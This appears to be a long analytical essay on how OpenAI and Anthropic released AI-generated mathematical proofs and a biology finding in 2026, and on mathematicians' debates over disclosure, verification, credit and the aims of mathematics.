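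*Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the group operates. Only the nine members take part in its discussions, and the Institute provides their legal, technical and press support. The members have to keep some information confidential but have signed nothing else that limits what they may say in public. Hairer admits that AI companies can ignore the group's advice and will try to use whatever it says for publicity.

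The mathematician Jerome Buzzi replied to Hairer that a company with the slightest interest in academic standards could simply have hired academics to explain those standards. Hairer had already partly answered this by arguing that mathematicians who refused to say how companies should publish could hardly complain about how companies did so, and that a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites".

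Both may be right, because OpenAI can now say that it consulted leading mathematicians, and the mathematicians have a public standard by which to judge it. The group's first recommendations are good evidence that OpenAI does not control it, since the group began by asking companies to stop doing what OpenAI was doing. AGMAI can advise a company to disclose how it got a result, but its description of itself mentions no right to inspect a company's records, so it cannot confirm that the disclosure is true.

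### What the group asked for, and what OpenAI did

AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible publication would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29, a week before OpenAI's release. When a mathematician fully understands a result, the advice is to follow the usual procedure of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. Most of the advice is for results that nobody yet understands.

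The table compares that advice with what OpenAI did, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the analysis by Leech and colleagues, and two news reports, Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) and Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on October 6 |
|---|---|
| No tests of advanced problems on private models | Continued the tests and defended them |
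| The model's name | Called it "an internal frontier model", the same one that had solved Navier–Stokes |
| The prompts | Published them for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for the same ten |
| The time taken and the estimated cost | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |
| A formalized proof where possible, and a clear statement of what is formalized | Formalized 300 main results, against 719 manuscripts, and promised more |
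| Thorough citations and conventional, readable papers | Published papers, and promised better citations and explanations in future releases |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with citation details for each paper and all earlier versions public; said it was looking at community-hosted alternatives |
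| How it chose the problems, and how many of similar difficulty it failed to solve | Gave the number attempted, about 4,000, but did not explain the choice in its announcement |
| Money for human understanding, which existing nonprofits would distribute | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs, without naming a sum |

OpenAI had only a week to act on this advice, which also included a request that companies release important results as soon as possible. The short deadline is a fair excuse for rough papers, thin citations and missing Lean proofs, but not for the missing prompts. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every result came from a single prompt to a single agent, so it probably had only a few hundred prompts, which it could have published in a file.

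The more likely reasons are commercial. The prompts could help rivals get similar results from their own models, and a detailed record of the model's reasoning would make good training data. OpenAI's announcement does not give these or any other reasons for stopping at ten. With almost no effort, OpenAI could also have listed the problems the model failed to solve, which would have helped mathematicians see where their own efforts might still matter most.

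The choice of repository has mattered less so far. OpenAI can alter or delete what it hosts, which is why AGMAI wanted someone else to run the repository. But OpenAI recorded its first withdrawals and corrections openly, and anyone may copy the manuscripts elsewhere. The risk will grow if later work depends on papers that OpenAI no longer has an interest in maintaining.

AGMAI wanted existing nonprofits to decide how to spend the money so that companies would not direct which results people study. If OpenAI picks the workshops itself, it will probably favor its most famous theorems. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but it would hardly count as separate, since most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

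OpenAI rejected the request to stop testing. It argues that it has to test its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for those fields, and that it is working to release this model. AGMAI objected that private models risk creating a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field", as Constantin reports. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the advice. That is true of AGMAI's opening request, but AGMAI wrote its other recommendations for companies that kept testing anyway. A company can therefore follow much of the advice without accepting its premise, and OpenAI followed roughly half of it.

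### What a success rate of 9% means

If OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of results, its success rate was about 9.3%, counting partial progress as success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classified 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems attempted.

Either figure is more useful than what OpenAI disclosed in August, when it presented ten successes without saying how often the model had failed. Readers can now see that the model fails at least nine times out of ten on problems like these, and can rule out that OpenAI picked 372 lucky results from millions of attempts.

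A mathematician cannot infer from the rate how likely the model is to solve a particular problem, because the rate depends on which problems were among the 4,000. Suppose 1,000 were fairly approachable and the model solved 30% of them, while the other 3,000 were very hard and it solved 2.4%. It would have solved 300 and 72, for a total of 372. OpenAI could have reported a rate of 30% for the same model if it had included only the approachable problems, or 2.4% if it had included only the hard ones.

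This worry is reasonable because OpenAI's reported success rate has already changed a great deal. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, about five times the October figure. Both numbers could be accurate if they describe different sets of problems, but an outsider who knows only the rates cannot tell whether the model did worse or the problems were harder.

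Leech and colleagues also compared the results with a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, ranked by AI systems rather than drawn up by OpenAI. The October papers appear to solve 90 of them, or 18%. If so, OpenAI probably did not reach 9% by filling its own list with easy, obscure questions. The evidence is weak, though, because the most important problems are not always the hardest, and AI systems may rank the kinds of problems they can solve higher.

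Selection also affects the cost estimate. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing into $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI describes the three hours as the average for a result, which may leave out failed attempts. If each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI paid for almost 11 attempts per result, and the cost was more like $1,100 to $11,000. Even at the upper figure, solving a serious open problem would cost less than a few months of a researcher's salary.

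### Checking a proof and checking how it came about

Lean checks a formalized proof with a small program, called the kernel, which accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone with a suitable computer can run it, and other people have written separate checkers in case the kernel has a bug.

People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean matches the original problem. For example, Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, defines division by zero as zero, so a careless translation of a problem could have an easy answer that the original does not. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. For the new result on the zeta function, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition, which leaves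 little room for a mistake. Some other results need many new definitions, and a specialist has to read every one.

Readers have to check the remaining manuscripts in the traditional way, and some were wrong. OpenAI withdrew three on October 7, less than a day after posting them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI had repaired another 14 by October 10. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level.

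Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) needed repair or withdrawal within four days. The errors were probably concentrated among the 420 or so manuscripts without a Lean proof, because Lean would catch a sign error in a formalized argument. If all 17 were in that group, the rate there was about 4%. Specialists had not yet read most of the group, so the final figure will almost certainly be higher.

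Errors can also spread from one paper to another, as the sign error did. One of the most admired results in the release is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release, and neither had been independently confirmed by October 10. Until they are, checking the 62 pages is not enough to establish that the theorem is true.

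None of this checking requires the model, but it can't verify OpenAI's account of how it obtained the results. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt, that the average result took three hours of computing, that the model tried about 4,000 problems, and that a person edited the paper on the zeta function only to make it more readable. These claims may all be accurate, but a proof would look the same if an employee had suggested the key idea or if the model had needed fifty attempts.

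The ten prompts and summaries cover less than 3% of the 372 results, and OpenAI chose which ten to publish. A summary is also weaker evidence than the full record of the model's reasoning, because it can leave out dead ends and outside help. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces".

None of this affects whether a theorem is true, but it matters a good deal for credit, since an employee who supplied the main idea would deserve to be an author. It also affects what can be concluded about AI from the results. Customers, governments and investors want to know what a model can do on its own. OpenAI was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars that autumn, so it had a strong interest in the part of its account that nobody else could check.

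If OpenAI released the model, outsiders could run the ten published prompts many times and count the successes. But the solutions are now on the internet, so a later version of the model may have seen them in training or may look them up, which could inflate the count. A fairer test would use problems that nobody has solved, although this would measure the model's general ability and not confirm how it obtained the 372 results. An independent auditor would have to read OpenAI's logs to confirm that, and AGMAI's recommendations do not include such an audit.

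Even a correct proof can teach people very little. Mathematicians will need months to find out whether the manuscripts contain important new ideas or mostly combine existing techniques, according to the Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the manuscripts but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all 372 would find some. On this view, most of the release's value depends on work that people have yet to do, and OpenAI has not said how much of that work it will pay for.

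### The Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's partial result was superseded on November 20, 45 days after the release, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He had used Anthropic's model, Claude, as he had for the Jacobian conjecture in July. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

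Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations that support Lean and its library, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the proof. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so checking that the formal statement was correct was much easier than reading the proof.

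The release followed some of AGMAI's recommendations and not others. It was more fully formalized than OpenAI's, because the whole proof is in Lean. Alpöge also described how he and Claude had found the proof, as AGMAI had asked. He says he started in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered the work toward one that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. His account shows who did what more clearly than most of OpenAI's manuscripts do, though outsiders have to take his word for it, as they do OpenAI's.

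Alpöge posted the proof on his own website, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). AGMAI had recommended a scholarly repository that guarantees permanent identifiers and a record of changes, which a personal website does not.

The largest departure from AGMAI's requests was the lack of a readable paper. AGMAI had asked companies to have a model rewrite each proof as a normal mathematical paper, even if the result fell short of human standards. Alpöge tried, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Publishing it would have helped nobody, and waiting until someone could explain the Lean proof might have delayed the proof's release by years.

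Alpöge's decision to publish immediately was therefore reasonable, and it fits AGMAI's wish for important results to appear as soon as possible. But mathematicians had hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would explain why the primes behave as they do, and so far they have not learned that from this one. AGMAI advises companies that release such results to help pay for people to understand them. The advice does not cover an employee who publishes a proof on a personal website, so it is unclear whether Anthropic should help pay in this case.

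## Whether AI companies and mathematicians want the same thing

OpenAI says it works on open problems in mathematics because it must test its unreleased models on hard science to build better tools for scientists, and because the solutions advance mathematics. Many mathematicians reject the second reason. On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 Fields medalists declared that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "are severely misaligned".

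Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted the declaration on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). More than 7,200 people had signed it by September 16, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians write about AI. A few months earlier, Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. By September he thought companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society", according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026).

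### The argument from proxy to goal

The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of mathematics. Their argument has five steps:

1. The main goal of mathematics is human understanding.
2. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because people seldom managed it without new ideas, which others then studied, simplified and taught.
3. AI companies solve famous problems as a benchmark, to show what their models can do.
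4. A model can now produce a solution that brings people little or no understanding.
5. A flood of such solutions could leave people understanding less than they otherwise would have, because it uses up problems that would have led them to new ideas.

If all this is right, the companies can harm mathematics even when every solution is correct.

The claim that understanding is the main goal is a value judgment. Someone who mainly wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could accept the rest of the argument and see no harm. The other steps are factual claims with varying support. Few of the critics deny that famous solutions used to bring new ideas, or that companies use open problems to test and advertise their models. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November shows that a model can help produce a solution that teaches people very little, at least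 at first. The prediction that such solutions will reduce future understanding has the least support, and the medallists make it cautiously, writing that mass production "could destroy fertile ground".

The argument resembles Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people make it their target. A school that trains pupils only for the exam may raise their marks without teaching them more. But OpenAI uses solved problems to measure what its models can do, and a solved problem is good evidence of that whether or not anyone understands the solution. The measure therefore still works for companies, which have been using it for a different purpose than mathematicians have.

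AI companies may also read too much into a model's success at mathematics. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, complains in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* that the companies like to suggest that a model that can solve mathematical problems can solve everything.

With AI, solved problems could stop being a sign of understanding even if understanding itself doesn't decline. The medallists therefore need a reason to think that AI solutions also reduce understanding. The best candidate is that mathematicians give credit to whoever solves a problem first, so few people will spend years on a problem that a model has already solved.

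One example of this comes from before AI could prove such theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He had already left academia to found a machine-learning company, and he hoped a young mathematician would write up the result. He now believes that by claiming it he "had killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

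This is only one story, but it suggests that withholding proofs does more damage than finding them quickly. Bessis took the credit without giving anyone a proof. A company does much the same when it announces solutions but withholds them, as OpenAI did for two weeks in September. Once the proofs are public, other mathematicians still don't get the credit, but they can learn from the arguments and stop working on settled questions.

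AGMAI made a similar point in October when it asked OpenAI to release work it was still holding back. TheHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quotes the group's view that understanding "should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for a Lean formalization. OpenAI had since said the formalization was complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

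### Rushed papers, missing credit and problems for students

The medallists also object that companies announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new methods or cited earlier work. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who is fairly optimistic about AI, makes a similar complaint about the writing in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026), calling OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written" despite their "tremendous ideas".

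This complaint seems to conflict with AGMAI's wish for results to come out as soon as possible. A company can satisfy both by posting a rough proof immediately and delaying publicity until specialists have a paper they can read. AGMAI also urged companies not to use mathematical results as marketing. Companies that followed this advice would have much less reason to rush an announcement.

Missing citations are a more serious problem than bad prose, because credit is most of what a mathematician gets for proving a theorem. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes recognizing his own work in the October release. His favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with a certain object from another branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers that rely on it turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer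 described this with admiration, not complaint, calling the solutions deeply creative and saying he was stunned.

His example shows how heavily a model's new ideas can depend on people's earlier work. Whether that is plagiarism depends largely on whether the paper credits the source. Even an honest company may struggle to give that credit, because a model can use an idea from its training data without any record of where the idea came from.

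The medallists' other concern is training. Supervisors often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and a model may now solve such a problem in an afternoon. Henry Bradford, another contributor to the collection, fears that bright young people will no longer have enough reason to spend years learning the subject. The immediate threat is more to how students prove themselves than to how they learn. They can still learn from a solved problem, but will find it hard to earn a doctorate with one because a thesis needs a new result.

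### Whether understanding is the goal

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and a member of AGMAI, disputes the value judgment at the start of the argument. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want to understand and solve problems to do so. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament is "wrong".

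Gowers agrees with much of the letter, including that mathematics faces a crisis. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

He is right that the medallists present one preference as if the whole profession shared it. But this brings mathematicians closer to the companies only if the problem-solvers just want to know the answers, and many of them want to find the answers themselves. In the collection of reactions, Nicholas Williams wrote that the change "feels sad for those of us who like to solve problems". Once a machine has found a proof, mathematicians who wanted to find it first have lost the chance, though those who mainly want to understand can still study it.

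The medallists could also answer the objection by separating the purpose of mathematics from the motives of mathematicians. A society may pay for mathematics to increase shared understanding even if individual mathematicians do it for the thrill of solving problems. Gowers himself suspects that most of the signatories are worried about this shared understanding.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto goes further than Gowers and sees no consensus on goals. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) lists his own goals as producing and understanding good mathematics and producing good mathematicians. He agrees that proving theorems was never the real aim. If it were, a computer could achieve it by applying the rules of logic to the axioms forever, regardless of what the theorems meant.

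Unlike the medallists, Litt thinks the basic cause of the trouble is the technology itself, not how the companies behave. Existing systems can already produce fairly good results for a few dollars each, so mathematicians need a plan that would still work if the companies lost interest in mathematics.

That argument is persuasive over years. Over a few months, the companies' behavior matters a good deal, because only OpenAI could run the model that produced the October results. OpenAI decided which problems to try, when to publish and how much to disclose about its failures. If models that good become cheap and public, new theorems will keep appearing in large numbers, but no single company will control when.

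At a summit OpenAI held in August, Litt described how mathematical progress might stall even after AI had become far better than people at mathematics. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) stresses that this was a story and not a prediction. He later blamed the possible stall on the design of academic institutions, and said it was plausibly the default outcome if they don't adapt. He expects them to adapt, and he expects an explosion of new mathematics to create more need than ever for people to make sense of it.

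In one of the two responses that Proofs and Prompts published, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians accepted geometric construction first, then symbolic calculation, and later computer-assisted proofs. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof covers thousands of pages that hardly anyone could fully absorb. Every mathematician relies on theorems they have not fully digested, so to Nguyen a library of machine proofs simply adds to the tools available.

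A proof nobody understands can still be valuable. If the theorem is true, people can build on it, and some will understand the new work even if they treat the theorem as a black box. But the proof of the classification of finite simple groups differs from a machine's proof because the people who wrote it understood their own parts. At first, there may be nobody who understands any part of a machine's proof, so somebody has to do that work from the beginning.

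Nguyen also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which took great ingenuity until satellite navigation made it easy. Nobody mourns the old methods. The comparison works poorly for mathematics if the goal is understanding, because sailors needed to know where they were, not why the method worked. It works much better for an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true. Nguyen adds that truths have value whether or not anyone can understand them, and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Agreeing with this means rejecting the medallists' first step, which Nguyen began by accepting.

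### Who made problems the target

The economist Joshua Gans blames mathematicians for making the Millennium Prize Problems a benchmark. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) points out that they chose the problems, supported the prizes, and never said that the solver had to be human. AI companies like benchmarks, so they predictably tried to solve these problems. Gans suggests that if the benefit came from working toward a solution, the money could have paid people to do that work instead of rewarding whoever finished.

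He has a point about the prize, though the Clay Mathematics Institute pays only after a solution has been published and other mathematicians have had at least two years to examine and accept it. The origin of a benchmark doesn't determine whether using it does harm. Even if mathematicians were careless in creating one, they can still object to harm from its use.

Gans makes three arguments against the harm itself. The first is that people had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for so long that they should already have gained most of the benefits of working toward a solution. This is doubtful, because a problem that no known method has solved is likely to need a new one, and the new method is often the most valuable thing the work produces.

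He then recalls that Grigori Perelman, a reclusive mathematician, solved another Millennium Problem in 2002, and that mathematicians offered him a Fields Medal instead of writing an open letter. But Perelman's papers contained ideas that other people could learn, and several groups spent years working them out in detail. The medallists say a solution should enter mathematics this way. Perelman also solved only one problem, while OpenAI released 372 groups of results in a day.

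Gans's best argument is that students can still work on solved problems. Gowers's childhood supports this. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, a case that Leonhard Euler had settled more than 200 years before. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand that part of mathematics much better. However, Gowers was "blissfully ignorant" of Euler's proof, while a doctoral student could easily look up the solution. Gans also concedes that people may need the extra motivation of an unclaimed prize.

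M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but finds their letter naive. He argues that companies have commercial objectives, so there was little reason to expect their goals to match those of mathematicians. Universities, for their part, have spent decades counting papers and citations. Doğan thinks it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He regrets that 25 such famous people did not use the occasion to demand a different system of rewards.

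Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, makes the harshest case against the profession. The medallists had written that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care". In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) responds by describing how the profession treated people whose work underlies the Navier–Stokes problem or is close to it. Universities denied Juliusz Schauder posts because of antisemitism, and many mathematicians declined to help him before the Germans murdered him. Decades before Karen Uhlenbeck won the Abel Prize, prospective employers told her that "people did not hire women". Pachter also writes that Berkeley's department once lost an important federal grant because it mentored students poorly.

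Pachter accepts that the companies' goals are misaligned with understanding. He offers evidence, much of it strong, against the medallists' picture of their own profession. This evidence weakens any proposal that simply returns control to the mathematicians who had it before. Like Doğan's criticism, it suggests that universities were already rewarding the wrong things before the models arrived. It doesn't show that understanding is the wrong goal or that companies serve it better.

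### How mathematicians reacted to the October release

The website's hosts began collecting reactions two days after OpenAI's release and soon had more than 100. They invited anyone to write in and published names without affiliations or career stages. People with strong feelings were presumably more likely to respond, so the collection shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is. The thousands of signatures on the declaration don't show how common its views are either, because nobody counted the people who read it and declined to sign.

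Tim Santens said he had thought a result like the new one on the zeta function was "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu recognized almost all the major open problems in group theory, the study of symmetry, on OpenAI's list. Wu had expected this day to come, but perhaps a year later. Sauer concluded that mathematicians should take a much broader view of what a mathematician does, rather than retreat to whatever still seems distinctively human.

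Henry Wilton was angrier, writing that the release would be "a great way" to destroy the mathematical community, if that were OpenAI's aim. In his view, mathematicians built up open problems as a resource over centuries, and OpenAI used them for its financial interests. He also objected that OpenAI's papers name no authors, which he took to imply that mathematics is no longer a human activity. OpenAI can fairly answer that crediting someone who did not have the idea would be dishonest.

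Wilton's complaint depends on open problems being hard to replace. Calegari thinks mathematics has plenty of open problems left. He notes that the October papers "made barely a dent" in the central problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. He argues that even solving all of those would not finish number theory, any more than the periodic table finished chemistry.

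Both of them may be right, on different timescales. New questions will appear, and solutions often suggest them, so Calegari's argument is a good reason not to expect the end of mathematics. But it does little to help a graduate student in group theory who spent three years on a problem that OpenAI solved in October and needs a new thesis topic now.

### What mathematicians proposed

The most carefully prepared proposal predates the autumn's disputes. *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60 people from 10 countries met in Leiden in September 2025, and that a smaller group then spent eight months drafting a text. They published it on June 2, 2026, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Around 3,000 people had signed it by August, according to *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026).

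*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes 23 recommendations for mathematicians, their organizations, funders and policymakers. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) recommends that mathematicians disclose their use of AI, look for earlier work that the model failed to cite, and formalize proofs where feasible. Universiteit Leiden (2026) adds that institutions should offer legal advice and codes of conduct to researchers who deal with AI companies, since an individual is in a weak position. Governments should regulate the industry and pay for public alternatives.

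Research with companies should meet the same standards as academic research. Portegies, who convened the group that drafted the Leiden recommendations, gives an example of a company falling short. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). Companies can ignore the recommendations, so their main effect will probably be on universities, journals and funders.

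The Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September, has less faith in cooperation. Its members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. They can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work, according to *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026). On October 7, the day after OpenAI's release, the association urged all mathematicians to stop working with the company. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote in *Statements* (2026), and it rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advanced mathematics.

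A boycott would not stop OpenAI from finding proofs, since nearly every October result came from a single prompt. It could still hurt OpenAI, which recruits mathematicians and benefits when independent experts check its results and call them important. If enough of them refused, the theorems would be much less useful as publicity. But the refusal would also delay the human understanding that AHM wants to protect, and OpenAI would need only a few good mathematicians to keep helping. For someone who believes that the companies are doing serious harm, refusing to help them may be right even if it changes nothing.

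Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) warn in *AI and Mathematical Research* that blanket bans on AI would not stop its development permanently and might lead people to hide their use of it. But they want rules that protect unpublished research by default and forbid anyone with privileged access to other people's research information from exploiting it. Such rules would matter to any mathematician who enters an unfinished idea into a company's model.

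Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities, government and industry form lasting partnerships guided by mathematicians. The summit, held at Harvard on October 22 and 23, had 32 participants from all three sectors. The partnerships should advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety, give priority to people, "particularly trainees", and leave humans in charge of the direction of mathematics. The report also recommends that universities make it easier to move between the sectors through flexible leave, joint appointments and internships.

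These terms suit companies fairly well because they bring in skilled people the companies want. The term that puts mathematicians in charge is more difficult. OpenAI has already refused AGMAI's request to stop testing private models on advanced problems, and a university that depends on the company for compute or internships will find it harder to insist.

The summit's recommendations on credit do not require any company's consent. The participants acknowledge that proving theorems has been the main measure of achievement for decades, but they want departments to value other work too. They would give less credit for being first, especially when AI could have produced the argument with little effort, and more for turning a verified machine proof into mathematics that people can read.

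This would weaken the priority system, which rewards people poorly anyway if a company can buy a first proof for a few thousand dollars. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes an alternative in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants a new and compelling "motivated explanation" to earn academic credit similar to what mathematicians have given for solving an open problem.

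Litt thinks it is unwise to reward skills, such as exposition, merely because AI is still worse at them. Models improve faster than universities change their rules, so by the time hiring committees give credit for explanations, models may be writing excellent ones. Explanations would then be another proxy that AI can produce in bulk.

Sanderson's idea is more convincing if people get credit for what they and their audience come to understand, regardless of who wrote the first draft. Departments already have some ways to judge this, such as asking a candidate to explain a proof at a blackboard and answer questions about it. That takes far longer than counting papers, and the Harvard participants admit that many of their changes will temporarily create more work for faculty.

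## Anthropic's enzyme search and who owns a discovery made with a company's model

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual group of genes in viruses. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same genes for years and had shared unpublished work with Claude. Mathematicians who recognize their ideas in a model's proof can usually point to a published paper, but Mestre had no such paper.

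### What Claude found

Anthropic had been running a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area since the spring, but did not confirm this until September 18. Five days later, it presented the laboratory's first result in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

Claude had been searching for unusual reverse transcriptases. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, and laboratories use them for many purposes, including gene editing. Public databases hold billions of protein sequences, far more than experts can read. Ordinary software sorts the sequences by features its developers chose in advance, so it misses oddities they did not expect. In Anthropic's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues tested whether a language model could notice such oddities by reading the DNA itself.

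Anthropic ran 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, processing 215.6 million tokens (word fragments or short strings of DNA letters). According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the best 20.

One of the 20 was a system that Anthropic named ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, viruses with very large genomes that infect bacteria. ART consists of a known reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, in which short guide sequences sit between repeats.

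Anthropic's scientists then showed that the repeats produce separate short RNA molecules when a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. The virus therefore probably uses them, but nobody knows what for. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it can edit a gene.

Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Others objected to the word "discovery". One biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized MIT Technology Review's reporting.

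Anthropic also gave slightly different accounts of how much people contributed. Its announcement limited their part to the first prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) found a larger human role in the technical report, which describes a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credited Claude with finding the system "mostly, though not entirely". The accounts are compatible if Claude spotted the repeats alone and people led the work of interpreting them. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

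### What the Copenhagen team had found

Mestre first came across these enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He told The New York Times that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre also kept drafts of his doctoral dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, according to Recul.

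He first raised the concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. By October 8 he had told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his team's. He did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work, and said he could not demonstrate it. He thought it more plausible that people and earlier scientific knowledge had guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" implied.

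Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point does not contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. If his team's drafts carry the dates he gives, the Copenhagen team noticed the repeats before Anthropic did, though Anthropic published first. Priority normally goes to whoever publishes first, but a scientist who learned of a result from someone else's draft would not deserve it.

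Claude could easily have found ART without help from Copenhagen. The enzyme was known, the sequences were public, and one agent reported that it could see the repeats "by eye". Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems. Several groups looking at the same stretch of DNA would be likely to notice the same thing, which weakens Anthropic's claim that the discovery was new but supports its claim to have made it independently.

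### What would settle whether the find was independent

The Copenhagen work could have reached the search through the model's training data or through a person who read the chats and steered the agents. Anthropic holds most of the relevant records for both routes.

An outside auditor could search the training data for the team's drafts, its nickname for the enzymes and its lists of genes. Finding them would show that the model had been exposed to the work. A failed search would be weaker evidence that it had not, because developers also train models on text that other models have rewritten, and a paraphrase might not match the search terms.

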